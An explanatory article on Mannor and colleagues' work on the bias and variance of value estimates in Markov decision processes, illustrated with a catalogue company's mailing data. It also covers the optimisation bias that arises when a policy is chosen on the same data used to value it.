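# Shie Mannor's early work on bias, variance and uncertainty in value estimates

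## What is a value estimate, and where does its error come from?

A value estimate is a forecast of how much a rule for making repeated decisions will earn over time. Firms use such forecasts to compare marketing plans, and economists use them to study how people choose when today's choice affects tomorrow's options. The forecast comes from a model fitted to a limited set of records, so it has some error. Shie Mannor, then at MIT, studied that error with Duncan Simester, Peng Sun and John Tsitsiklis in a 2004 conference paper and a 2007 journal article.

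The main example is a company that sells women's clothing by mail. Every two or three weeks, it must decide which past customers to send a new catalogue. Each mailing costs about 65 cents. The company can't judge a mailing by the next two weeks' sales, because a customer who gets nothing today may still order from an older catalogue, and a catalogue that brings no order now may bring one later. But it has years of records showing who received what and who bought. An analyst can fit a model to those records and use it to estimate what a new mailing rule would earn per customer. Before switching to the new rule, the company would like to know how far to trust that estimate.

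### The model

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes repeated decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the catalogue case, the state summarizes a customer's history. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) sorts customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how many items they had bought and the average price of those items, with four levels for each measure. The actions are "mail" and "don't mail". The reward is the profit from the customer in that period, less the cost of mailing. Each transition probability is the chance that a customer in one state moves to another after a given action.

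"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Two customers in the same state have the same prospects under the model, even if one got there through a burst of orders last spring and the other through ten years of occasional shopping.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice can be random, such as mailing to customers in a given state 60% of the time. The discount factor, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each period it lies in the future. At α = 0.98, a dollar that arrives fifty periods from now counts as about 36 cents. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of course notes that uses γ for the factor, gives two reasons for discounting. People generally prefer money now to money later, and the process may stop at any step, in which case the later rewards never come.

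The value function, Y, is the expected total discounted reward from each state under a given policy. It is a list with one number per state. Once the analyst has settled on a policy, two ingredients determine it. P is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one period under that policy. R is a list of the expected one-period rewards, again one per state. Then

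Y = R + αPR + α²P²R + … = (I − αP)⁻¹R

The first term is this period's reward, the second is the expected reward one period later, the third is the expected reward two periods later, and so on. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the exponent −1 means matrix inversion. The short form on the right follows because the value of a state is this period's reward plus the discounted value of the customer's next state, or Y = R + αPY. Solving for Y gives the formula. With 64 states, this means solving 64 linear equations in 64 unknowns, which a computer does immediately.

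### From records to a number

The catalogue company has to estimate P and R, which a textbook exercise would provide, from its records. For each state and action, Mannor and colleagues count how often the records show that action in that state. The share of those occasions that led to each next state is the estimated transition probability, and the average reward on the occasions that led there is the estimated reward. Suppose the records contain 1,000 occasions on which the company mailed to customers in some state, and 120 of those customers moved to a particular other state and brought in $3,600 in total. The estimated probability of that move is then 0.12, and its estimated reward is $30.

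The analyst then weights the figures for "mail" and "don't mail" by how often the policy under study would choose each one. That gives an estimated table P̂ and an estimated list R̂ (the hats mark estimates), and these go into the formula in place of the true ones:

Ŷ = (I − αP̂)⁻¹R̂

This is the plug-in estimate. The policy being evaluated need not be the one that produced the records. The company can estimate the value of a mailing rule it has never followed, provided it has tried the relevant actions in the relevant states.

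In *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, a companion study on the same company, Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006) argue against fitting a smooth response curve to all the customers together instead of using plain counts. A curve of a fixed shape will follow the data where there are many customers but may be badly wrong where there are few, which matters if the new policy moves customers into that region. Plain counts avoid this problem, though they are imprecise where records are sparse. The multinomial distribution, which extends coin tossing to more than two outcomes, also describes exactly how such counts scatter around the true probabilities, so an analyst can calculate the error in Ŷ.

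An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Suppose the company collected its records many times, each time from a new set of customers, and computed Ŷ each time. The bias is the average of these estimates minus the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root is the standard deviation. The company has only one set of records, so even an estimate with no bias can be far off if its variance is large.

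### Chance in the world and chance in the data

A second kind of spread is easy to confuse with this one. Even if the company knew the true P and R exactly, it couldn't say what a particular customer would spend. Mannor and colleagues call this spread of outcomes internal variance. They tie it to an experiment that fixes the model, starts many simulated customers in the same state, applies the same policy to all of them for the same number of periods, and compares their totals. The totals differ because some customers buy repeatedly and others never come back. *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes* (Sobel, 1982) had already given formulas for this variance.

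Parametric variance is the spread of the value estimate that comes from estimating the model with a finite sample. Suppose we draw a set of records, estimate P and R from it, and compute the average outcome over so many customers that individual luck no longer matters. If we repeat this with new records, the averages still differ, because each set gives a slightly wrong P̂ and R̂ of its own.

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, say that the catalogue firm "only cares about the parametric variance". To see why, suppose the total profit from a single customer has a standard deviation of $100, and the firm has a million customers who behave independently. Chance differences between customers then nearly average out, and the standard deviation of the average profit per customer is $100 divided by the square root of a million, or 10 cents.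 But if the estimated model puts the value of a customer $1 too high, the error applies to every customer, and the firm's forecast of total profit is $1 million too high. The firm can reduce this error only with more or better data, not by adding customers to the mailing list.

Someone who holds a single investment portfolio gets only one run of the process and can't average over many, so they have to worry about chance as well as errors in the model. Mannor and colleagues give this as a case where internal variance matters in its own right. The same is true of any high-stakes decision that someone makes only once or a few times.

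### Why errors in P and errors in R behave differently

The plug-in estimate depends on R and P in different ways. R appears only once in each term of the sum, so an error in R̂ causes a proportional error in Ŷ. Over many samples, the errors that make Ŷ too high cancel those that make it too low. So when the analyst knows P exactly and only R̂ is uncertain, the value estimate has variance but no bias.

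P appears as P, P², P³ and so on, so errors in it multiply with one another. Even if those errors average to zero in P, they generally don't in its powers. For example, the average of 8 and 12 is 10, whose square is 100, but the average of 8² and 12² is 104.

In an invented example, a customer is either active or lapsed. An active customer brings in $10 a period and stays active with probability 0.9. A customer who lapses never returns and brings in nothing more. With a discount factor of α = 0.98, an active customer is worth 10 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.9), or about $84.75.

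- Say the analyst knows the 0.9 but has to estimate the reward, and is equally likely to arrive at $8 or $12. The value estimates are then $67.80 and $101.69. Both are wrong, but their average is right.
- Say instead that the analyst knows the $10 and is equally likely to estimate the probability of staying active as 0.85 or 0.95. The average of those two is still the true 0.9. The value estimates are now $59.88 and $144.93, and they average $102.40, which is almost $18 too high.

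The error in Ŷ depends heavily on the discount factor α. At α = 0.5, the same errors in the probability would make the average only four cents too high, because the later terms of the sum, where the errors have compounded, add almost nothing. As α approaches one, a small error in P̂ can produce a large error in Ŷ.

The errors in this example are much larger than those in the catalogue data, where the bias for a policy chosen in advance is small compared with the standard deviation. The bias is also not always upward. Sun (2003), in the MIT doctoral thesis *Constructing Learning Models from Data*, notes that the value is neither a convex nor a concave function of the error in P; it curves upward in some models and downward in others.

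The error in R̂ also contributes to the bias when it is correlated with the error in P̂. This happens in the catalogue model, where the reward depends on the move between states, because a customer who buys both changes state and brings in money. A sample that happens to contain too many buyers therefore distorts P̂ and R̂ together. Mannor and colleagues include a separate term for this contribution in their formula.

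### What the analysis takes for granted

Mannor and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, and a model that stays the same over time. They also treat the number of times each action occurs in each state as fixed, although in real records those counts depend partly on which states customers happened to reach.

They also assume that the records contain every action in every state at least once, although evaluating a particular policy requires only the actions that policy uses. They expect this to be a mild requirement because past practice usually varies a good deal. Simester and colleagues give reasons to believe this for the company they studied, which ran regular randomised mailing tests and kept changing its selection models. On average it mailed to 59% of its customers in each period, but the share ranged from 9% for some of the less valuable customers to 93% for some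 of the most valuable, so for these groups there is much less evidence about one of the two actions. Counting can't help where there is no evidence at all, and the 2007 article offers a Bayesian version that starts from prior beliefs. Counting also assigns a probability of zero to moves that are possible but don't occur in the sample. Mannor and colleagues acknowledge that this adds some bias, and leave it out of their calculation by treating such moves as impossible.

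The most doubtful assumption is that the data come from a Markov process. A model with 64 states can't capture everything relevant about a shopper. Sun explains in the thesis that a state in the model may combine many "true" states, in a mix that depends on how the company was mailing when it collected the data. If the mailing policy changes, so does the mix, and with it the transition probabilities. This error doesn't depend on sample size, so a confidence interval built from parametric variance would miss it entirely. In their 2007 experiments, Mannor and colleagues made sure the Markov assumption held by sampling single observations (one customer in one mailing period) instead of whole customer histories. That is a fair way to test the formulas, but a company can learn little from it about how well its own 64 states describe its customers.

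### The two papers

The work grew out of the catalogue project. Simester supervised Sun's thesis, in which Sun thanks Tsitsiklis for advice on the direction of the research. One chapter already deals with the effect of random noise in the estimated parameters. Sun had moved to Duke University by the time the 2004 paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Banff. In the paper, Mannor and colleagues give formulas for the bias and variance of the value when the policy is fixed, using the older names "cost-to-go" and "profit-to-go" for the value. They set aside the case where the analyst uses the same data to search for the best policy. They warn that this search may add bias, because actions with too few samples can look better than they are, and they list estimating that bias as an open question.

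The journal *Management Science* received the longer article in July 2004 and published it in February 2007, after four revisions. By then Mannor was at McGill University. The article addresses the question the conference paper left open, and shows on the catalogue data that the estimated value of an optimised policy is too high on average.

Mannor and his three coauthors describe their 2007 article as, to their knowledge, "the first paper to study parametric bias and variance in MDPs". Their own survey of earlier work shows that this claim is narrow. Other researchers had used simulation to study how parameter errors affect a computed value. Studies in finance had examined how uncertain model parameters should change a portfolio, though the uncertainty there came from parameters that shift over time and from investors learning as they go. Mannor and his coauthors claim as new a direct calculation,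 from the counts and rewards in a finite sample, of how far the value of a policy is likely to be off. Their own earlier conference paper had already done this. The article's reference list omits that paper, although the acknowledgments thank the participants at the 2004 conference.

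## How far off is the estimate for a policy fixed in advance?

Suppose the catalogue company chooses a new mailing rule before anyone looks at the records. The plug-in estimate of that rule's value will be slightly off on average and much further off in any single sample. Mannor and colleagues work out both amounts in the 2007 article by writing the estimated model as the true one plus a small error and tracing that error through the value formula.

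### Tracing the error

The estimates are P̂ = P + ΔP and R̂ = R + ΔR, where the errors ΔP and ΔR average to zero over repeated samples. The value is Y = XR, where X = (I − αP)⁻¹. The entry of X in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to state j by a customer who starts in state i, with later visits discounted.

The plug-in estimate needs the inverse of I − αP − αΔP. This expands in the same way as 1/(a − b) = 1/a + b/a² + b²/a³ + …, which gives

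(I − αP̂)⁻¹ = X + αXΔPX + α²XΔPXΔPX + …

Multiplying by R + ΔR, and sorting the terms by how many errors each one contains, gives

Ŷ = Y + X(ΔR + αΔPY) + αXΔPX(ΔR + αΔPY) + …

The second term is linear in the errors, and the third contains products of two errors. Mannor and colleagues drop the terms with products of three or more because the errors are usually small. In their catalogue subsamples, the average error in a feasible transition probability was about 0.0006.

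The one-error term averages to zero, so it adds no bias, but it accounts for nearly all of the spread. The covariance matrix of the estimates is approximately XWXᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. W is zero off the diagonal, because the errors in different states are independent. Its diagonal entry for state i is

W_ii = Σₐ [π(a|i)² / N_i^a] × Var(reward + α × Y(next state))

Here π(a|i) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state i, and N_i^a is the number of records of that action in that state. The variance measures how much the reward plus the discounted value of the customer's next state varies from one such record to the next.

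The estimate is therefore noisy for a policy that often chooses a rarely tried action. Suppose a state has 10,000 records and the company mailed in 93% of them, as it did for some of its best customers. The estimate for a policy that always mails in that state uses 9,300 records, while the estimate for one that never mails there uses 700. If individual records are equally noisy for both actions, the state contributes about thirteen times as much variance to the second estimate.

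The two-error term doesn't average to zero. Its average is the bias:

bias ≈ α²XQY + αXB

Q is the average of ΔPXΔP, and B is the average of ΔPXΔR. The article expresses both in terms of the counts, using the multinomial covariances of the estimated probabilities. Read from left to right, Q describes a customer who leaves a state with slightly wrong probabilities, moves among the states (the X in the middle), and again leaves a state with slightly wrong probabilities. If the two states differ, their errors are independent and the product averages to zero, so only returns to the same state contribute to Q. B works the same way, except that the second error is in the reward.

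So in a model where customers can never stay in a state or come back to it, Q and B are both zero and this bias disappears. In the catalogue model, customers repeat states frequently, since a customer who does nothing for two weeks often stays in the same state.

Q, B and W all shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the count for the least-observed state and action that the policy uses, so the bias and variance do too. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks only like 1/√N. A hundred times more data cuts the bias to a hundredth and the standard deviation to a tenth. The article proves that the ratio of standard deviation to bias grows at least as fast as √N, provided the counts for different states and actions grow at comparable rates.

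Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, derive essentially the same covariance differently. They treat the value as the solution of an equation involving P and R, and work out how the solution changes when P and R change. Their model assumes that the reward and the next state are independent once the action is known. This assumption doesn't hold in the catalogue model.

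### One customer, by hand

In a small invented example, which comes from neither paper, an active customer brings in 1 each period and then stays active with probability p = 0.5. Customers who leave never return. With α = 0.9, the true value of an active customer is 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.818, and the relevant entry of X is also 1.818. The analyst knows the reward but estimates p from N = 100 observations, so the estimate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

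- The bias is α² × 1.818³ × 0.0025, or about +0.012. The next terms in the series would add only about 0.0002.
- The standard deviation is α × 1.818² × 0.05, or about 0.149.

If the customer instead brings in 1 only on leaving, like a fee for closing an account, the true value is 0.5/0.55, or 0.909. The Q part of the bias is still positive, at +0.00609. The B part is −0.00744, because a sample with too few departures both overstates how long customers stay and understates the income from fees. The total bias is about −0.0014, so the estimate is now slightly too low on average. Its standard deviation is 0.0165.

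In both versions the standard deviation is about twelve times the bias, so removing the bias would barely help. In the first version, it would reduce the root-mean-square error from 0.1493 to 0.1488. Mannor and colleagues wrote in 2004 that correcting the bias "is not useful" because the noise is typically much larger.

Other researchers have looked for unbiased estimators. *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator* (Grünewälder and Obermayer, 2009) relates the best such estimator to three standard methods, including least-squares temporal-difference learning and Monte Carlo estimation. Least-squares temporal-difference learning gives the same answer as the plug-in estimate when the model has a finite number of states. Monte Carlo estimation averages the total rewards seen in complete histories under the policy. This average is unbiased, but it doesn't use all the information in the data. *Model-based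 Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for processes of fixed length, the average's variance is generally larger than necessary, while the plug-in estimate reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples. An analyst who insists on zero bias may well get a less accurate estimate.

### From formulas to a confidence interval

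The formulas for bias and variance contain the true P and R, which the analyst doesn't have. Mannor and colleagues substitute the estimated P and R, so the bias and standard deviation they report are themselves estimates.

An interval also requires knowing the shape of the distribution. The estimated probabilities and rewards are roughly normal in large samples, and Ŷ is a smooth function of them, so a standard theorem makes Ŷ roughly normal too. A 95% interval is then the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations. The analyst can also subtract the estimated bias from the estimate first. For a weighted average of the states' estimated values with fixed weights c, the variance is cᵀXWXᵀc. According to the article, the same theorem could have produced the variance formula directly, but it doesn't give the bias and takes extra work to apply when some states have far more records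 than others.

This argument is weak in that it treats the counts N_i^a as fixed. Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025) largely fix this in *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*. They let each past action depend on everything that happened before it and still prove that the plug-in value is asymptotically normal, as long as every action keeps occurring in every state often enough and the influence of the distant past fades. They take the rewards as known, so their variance covers only errors in estimating P. They also leave open how accurate the intervals are in samples of ordinary size.

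Wang and colleagues replace the formula with simulation. Their method estimates the model, generates many artificial data sets from it, re-estimates the value on each, and uses the spread of the results. It can use fragments of histories as well as complete ones. They cite 2021 experiments in which a simpler method, resampling single recorded transitions, got the spread wrong because it ignored the dependence between transitions in the same history.

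### The Bayesian version

In the article's online appendix, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) instead treat the data as given and the true model as uncertain. They give each expected reward a normal prior and each row of transition probabilities a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding imaginary observations to the real counts. The resulting formulas look almost identical to the article's. With no imaginary observations, the covariances of the transition probabilities differ only in that N + 1 replaces N in one place.

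But the Bayesian correction goes in the opposite direction from the classical one. In the first one-customer example, the classical estimate is too high by 0.012 on average, so an analyst who observes p̂ = 0.5 and corrects for bias reports 1.806. In the Bayesian version, the average true value given the data is 0.012 higher than the plug-in figure, so the analyst reports 1.830. Both corrections come from the curve in the value formula, but the first averages over possible data and the second over possible true values. The difference is small compared with a standard deviation of 0.149, which is another reason the correction matters little.

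### What the catalogue data showed

The company's records covered 1.72 million customers and 133 mailings between 1996 and 2002, with about 164 million observations, each of one customer in one mailing period. Mannor and colleagues treated the 64-state model fitted to all the data as the truth. They then split the data at random into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations and estimated the value of the company's existing mailing policy from each. They averaged each estimate over the 64 states with equal weights.

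At α = 0.98 the full-data value was $28.54. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, with a standard deviation of $0.97. The 11-cent difference was not statistically significant. The spread was much more serious, because 95% of the estimates should fall between $26.59 and $30.49, even though each one used more than half a million observations.

They repeated the exercise with other discount factors. The bias and standard deviation in the table below are percentages of the full-data value, from splits into 100 subsamples of about 1.6 million observations. The bias is an average of absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The last two columns come from splits into 250 subsamples and show how often an estimate fell within one or two calculated standard deviations of the full-data value. For a normal distribution, these rates should be about 68% and 95%.

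| α | Bias (%) | Standard deviation (%) | Within one SD (%) | Within two SDs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.12 | 3.57 | 67.68 | 95.44 |
| 0.900 | 0.14 | 3.37 | 69.12 | 94.84 |
| 0.950 | 0.19 | 3.26 | 67.88 | 94.76 |
| 0.980 | 0.42 | 3.33 | 68.84 | 95.52 |
| 0.991 | 0.99 | 3.88 | 66.60 | 94.92 |
| 0.996 | 2.38 | 5.26 | 63.04 | 92.20 |

The formulas work very well up to α = 0.98. An analyst with a single subsample could have used them to calculate an accurate margin of error without seeing the other 249.

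Mannor and colleagues had already tested the formulas on artificial data in the 2004 paper. They generated random chains with ten states, set α = 0.9, and drew 1,000 samples from each. With up to 400 observations per state, the shares of estimates within one and two calculated standard deviations were close to 68% and 95%. The chains are Markov by construction and no state is hard to reach, so this test is about as favorable to the formulas as possible.

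In the catalogue figures, the standard deviation falls more slowly than the theory predicts. If it shrank like 1/√N, going from 657,000 to 1.6 million observations would cut it from 3.4% of the value to about 2.2%, but the table has 3.33%. Similarly, in the 2004 paper it fell from 6.4% with 0.66 million transactions per segment to 2.9% with 16.26 million, where the rule predicts 1.3%. The 2007 article says only that the gains from more data slow down. The equal weights may be part of the reason, because they count a state with few observations as much as one with many, and large-sample rules are least reliable where the counts are small. The published figures aren't enough to test that guess.

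### Where the approximation strains

The table shows the first limit, which comes when α is close to one. The 2004 paper shows that the neglected terms die away if the size of ΔP is less than (1 − α)/α, which is about 0.020 at α = 0.98 and 0.004 at α = 0.996. In the 250 catalogue subsamples, the largest error in any one transition probability averaged 0.011. The errors in a row sum to zero, so the absolute errors in the row containing the largest error add up to at least 0.022 on average. By the usual row-sum measure of size, ΔP is therefore typically too large to meet the condition even at α = 0.98. The intervals still worked well there, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. At α = 0.996, ΔP exceeds the limit by a factor of five or more, and the intervals do get worse.

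Mannor and colleagues blame the drop in coverage at a discount factor of 0.996 on the neglected terms, but the bias could explain most of it. The bias there is about 0.45 standard deviations, and the notes to their results say that they measured coverage by counting how often the uncorrected estimate fell near the full-data value. If the estimates follow a normal distribution shifted by 0.45 standard deviations, about 63% should fall within one standard deviation of the full-data value and 93% within two. They observed 63.04% and 92.20%. The comparison is rough because the bias and the coverage come from subsamples of different sizes, but the bias may be worth correcting after all at discount factors this high.

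Pananjady and Wainwright (2019), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, give bounds on the plug-in error that hold in finite samples. The bounds apply once the number of observations per state exceeds 1/(1 − α)² multiplied by a constant and by a factor that grows slowly with the number of states. They show that some such requirement is unavoidable in general when rewards are noisy. Leaving the constants aside, 1/(1 − α)² is 2,500 at α = 0.98 and 62,500 at α = 0.996. The catalogue subsamples had about 10,000 observations per state, which falls between the two. Because the constants are unspecified, an analyst can't use this comparison to decide whether a sample is large enough, but it does suggest why trouble began where it did.

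Rare transitions are a second problem. Suppose one mailing in 1,000 to customers in some state brings in a $500 order. With 1,000 records, there is a 37% chance that the data contain no such order. In those samples, the estimated income from these orders and their contribution to the estimated variance are both zero, so the interval is too narrow. The Bayesian version does better here if the analyst knows enough to include the possibility of such orders in the prior.

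Pananjady and Wainwright find the same weakness in theory. Their error bound for the plug-in estimate has an extra term that depends on the gap between the most and least valuable states, and this term dominates when very large rewards are very rarely reached. They propose splitting the data into parts, averaging within each part, and taking the median of the averages, so that one extreme order can't change the result much. In simulations of chains built to have this problem, with 10,000 observations per state, the median method consistently beat the plug-in estimate, though it can't recover an event that is missing from the records. They also prove that, if rewards are only assumed to be bounded, the plug-in estimate's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

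If the company gradually stops trying an action in some state, more data may not help either. Su and colleagues show that if the probability of trying the action falls so fast that its sum over all time is finite, then for some models no estimator of the transition probabilities has the usual large-sample behaviour. A company that has permanently stopped mailing a group of customers can collect records for decades without narrowing the interval for a rule that would mail them.

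The formulas also assume that the data come from a Markov process. In the 2004 catalogue test, Mannor and colleagues kept each customer's history in one piece. The calculated standard deviations fitted less closely than on the artificial chains, which they attributed to the data not coming from a real Markov process. In 2007 they sampled individual observations instead, and the fit was close. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the formulas may be less accurate when applied to real customers' full histories.

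## Why does an optimised policy look better than it is?

In practice, the catalogue company would rarely estimate the value of a mailing rule chosen in advance. It would have a computer search for the rule with the highest estimated value, then use that estimate as its forecast. Searching this way makes the forecast too high on average.

### The argument

The errors in the estimated rewards and transition probabilities average to zero over repeated samples, but in any one sample some are favourable. The search picks the actions that look best in that sample, either because they are good or because their errors are favourable. The errors for the chosen actions therefore tend to be favourable instead of averaging to zero. Simester and colleagues describe two ways an action can look too good, which are that its estimated reward is too high or that its estimated transitions lead too often to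 valuable states.

A short proof makes this precise. Call the truly best policy π* and the policy with the highest estimated value π̂.

1. In every sample, the estimated value of π̂ is at least as high as that of π*, or the search would have picked π* instead.
2. π* doesn't depend on the sample, so its estimate is right on average, apart from the small fixed-policy bias.
3. The average estimate for π̂ is therefore at least the true value of π*.
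4. No policy is truly worth more than π*, so the true value of π̂ is at most that.

On average, the estimated value of π̂ is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher if the data sometimes lead to the wrong choice of policy. This is true even if the estimate for each individual policy is unbiased. Mannor and colleagues warn that their bias and variance formulas do not apply to π̂, because both assume errors that average to zero.

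### Two identical actions

Their example has one state and two actions, both with random rewards of mean zero, so every policy is worth zero. The analyst has n records of each action, computes the average reward for each, and picks the action with the larger average. Both averages are negative only about a quarter of the time, so the larger one is positive on average.

For illustration, suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and n is 100. Each average then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the larger of the two has an expected value of 1/√(100π), or about 0.056. The reward recurs every period, so at α = 0.98 the value estimate is on average 50 times that, or about 2.8, although the true value is 0. If the analyst had picked either action in advance, the estimate would have been unbiased.

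In this tied case the optimisation bias shrinks like 1/√n, more slowly than the fixed-policy bias. The standard deviation shrinks at the same rate, so the optimisation bias stays at about 0.56 standard deviations of a single action's estimate however much data the analyst collects. The fixed-policy bias can be ignored in large samples because it becomes small relative to the noise, but this argument doesn't apply to the optimisation bias.

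Splitting the same number of records unevenly between two actions increases the expected excess. It is 0.008 per period with 5,000 records of each action, but almost 0.016 with 9,300 of one and 700 of the other. About 93% of that larger excess comes from the samples in which the rarely tried action has the higher estimate. Mannor and colleagues pointed to this danger in 2004, when they left the problem open.

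More options also mean more chances for a lucky error. With 64 states and two actions, there are 2⁶⁴ policies, or about 18 quintillion, that make a definite choice in every state. Their estimates are far from independent, since they all use the same 128 sets of counts, so the bias is much smaller than that many independent estimates would produce. This dependence also means that no simple formula gives the size of the bias. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Van Hasselt considers estimating the excess and subtracting it, and notes that it depends on the number of actions and on unknown distributions.

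### Two separate harms

When the two actions are identical, the company loses no money by choosing either one, even though its forecast is wrong. Suppose instead that the second action has an average reward of −0.1, so that always taking it is worth −5 at α = 0.98. With 100 records of each action, the analyst picks the second one 24% of the time. This lowers the true value by 1.20 on average, which is the suboptimality. The estimate also exceeds the true value of the chosen action by 2.20 on average, which is the optimisation bias.

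With 400 records of each action, the suboptimality falls to 0.39 and the bias to 0.52. Both now shrink faster than 1/√n, because there is starting to be enough data to tell the actions apart.

The optimisation bias is larger than the suboptimality in both cases, and the proof above explains why. The average estimate lies above the value of the best policy, and the average true value of the chosen policy lies below it. The optimisation bias is the whole gap between these two averages, while the suboptimality is only the part below the best policy's value. So, leaving aside the fixed-policy bias, the average loss from picking the wrong policy can't exceed the average inflation of the estimate. This is useful because a company can measure the inflation without knowing the best policy, which it would need to know to measure the suboptimality.

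### Choosing on one sample and valuing on another

To address the inflated estimate, Mannor and colleagues propose splitting the records at random into a calibration sample and a validation sample. The analyst fits a model to the calibration sample and finds the best policy in that model. The analyst then fits a second model to the validation sample and computes the same policy's value in that model, without optimising again.

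This works because the errors in the validation sample did not influence the choice of policy. Relative to that sample, the policy was fixed in advance, so the formulas for bias, variance and confidence intervals apply again. In the example with two identical actions, the validation estimate averages zero, the correct value.

They have no such remedy for suboptimality, and they doubt that a general one exists, since the loss comes from information missing from the data. The company can use validation to learn what its policy is worth, but not to improve it. The robust and percentile criteria that Mannor later worked on change how the policy is chosen.

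Splitting the data also makes both the choice of policy and the estimate of its value less accurate. In the example with unequal actions, if the analyst uses 50 of the 100 records of each action for calibration and 50 for validation, the chance of picking the worse action rises from 24% to 31%, and the average loss from 1.20 to 1.54. The standard deviation of the value estimate rises from 5 to about 7. One of the journal's referees asked how to divide a fixed amount of data, and Mannor and colleagues replied only that the trade-off "can often be resolved empirically". Optimising again on all the records after validation will probably give a better policy, but the validated estimate is for the earlier policy.

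A more serious problem arises when the estimates from both samples share the same error. Many economists fit a response curve of an assumed shape instead of using plain counts, and such a curve may overestimate the response of a group with few customers. Optimising on the calibration sample then favours policies that move customers into that group. The validation sample has nearly the same mix of customers, so the curve fitted to it overestimates the same group's response and gives a similarly inflated value for the policy.

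Plain counts avoid this error. But if the 64 states are poorly defined, both samples also share that flaw, so validation will not detect it. A trial on real customers could, and Simester and colleagues ran a large field test of their mailing model.

### Optimised mailing policies in the catalogue data

Mannor and colleagues tried the split on the catalogue records. They drew calibration samples of different sizes, found the best policy for each, and estimated its value from the remaining records. As before, they treated the model fitted to all the data as the truth. At α = 0.98 the best policy in that model was worth $33.59 per customer.

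When 1% of the data, or about 1.6 million observations, was used for calibration, the calibration estimate exceeded the validation estimate by $2.12, or about 6.3% of the optimal value. For the company's existing policy, samples of the same size gave an average bias of about 12 cents and a standard deviation of about 95 cents. The optimisation bias was therefore more than fifteen times the existing policy's bias and about twice its standard deviation. If the optimised policy's estimate is about as noisy as the existing policy's, a 95% interval around it would usually miss the true value.

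They then used 20% of the data for calibration and repeated the split 100 times for each discount factor. They say in their notes that these samples had roughly eight million observations, but 20% of 164 million is about 33 million. The figures below are percentages of the optimal value.

| α | Optimisation bias (%) | Suboptimality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| 0.900 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
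| 0.925 | 1.59 | 0.77 |
| 0.950 | 1.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.980 | 1.59 | 0.87 |
| 0.991 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.996 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

At α = 0.98 the bias is about 53 cents and the suboptimality about 29 cents. The bias is larger than the suboptimality in every row, as the proof implies. Mannor and colleagues summarise the two as around 2% and around 1%, but the columns average 1.35% and 0.74%, so both summary figures are high. They also mention that valuing both policies on overlapping data may make the suboptimality look smaller than it is.

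The excess is an average and does not appear in every split. At α = 0.98, the difference between the two estimates had a standard deviation of 1.42%. If the differences are roughly normal, the calibration estimate would be lower than the validation estimate in about one split in eight.

Going from 1% to 20% of the data cut the bias from 6.3% to 1.59%. A 1/√n rule predicts 1.4%, so the catalogue data behave much like the tied example. This could be because mailing and not mailing are nearly equally good for many kinds of customer, but the article doesn't test this. It also doesn't explain why the bias falls at the highest discount factors, where the fixed-policy bias and the standard deviation both rise. Mailing more often may have such large long-run benefits there that the better choice is easier to identify.

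The company still had good reason to optimise. Its existing policy was worth $28.54 per customer and the best policy $33.59, a gain of $5.05, or almost 18%. The 29 cents lost by optimising on a fifth of the data is small by comparison. The $33.59 is probably a little high as a forecast for future customers, because the policy was optimised on the same data used to value it. If the bias keeps shrinking like 1/√n, the excess is about 0.7%, or 24 cents, which still leaves most of the gain.

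The companion study by Simester and colleagues shows the same pattern with a finer model of the same firm's customers. They optimised the mailing policy once with records from 1.64 million customers and once with records from 100,000 of them. The smaller sample gave a higher estimate at all five interest rates they tried, by 5.6% to 6.8%. At a monthly rate of 0.87%, the estimated value of the optimal policy was $275.45 with the smaller sample and $260.03 with the larger one.

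### The optimizer's curse

A year before the 2007 article, the same journal published a general account of this bias, Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler worked at Duke's business school, as Sun did, but Mannor and colleagues don't cite them.

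In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. With two options it would be 0.56, the same multiple of the standard deviation as in the two-action example. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in their simulations of options with unequal values. The 0.85 did not change, but the corrected results show that, as the true values move apart, disappointment shrinks more slowly than they had first reported.

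The basic observation is older still. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 paper on competitive bidding and a 1974 note on biased revenue estimates for investment projects. In 2007, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, published a paper on the bias with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, without knowing of Smith and Winkler's work. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is the optimistic estimate and that the decision itself may be perfectly good.

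Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how the true values of such options usually vary. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with each estimate and ranks the options by the resulting averages. With a normal prior and normal errors, this pulls each estimate towards the prior's centre, and the noisiest estimates move most.

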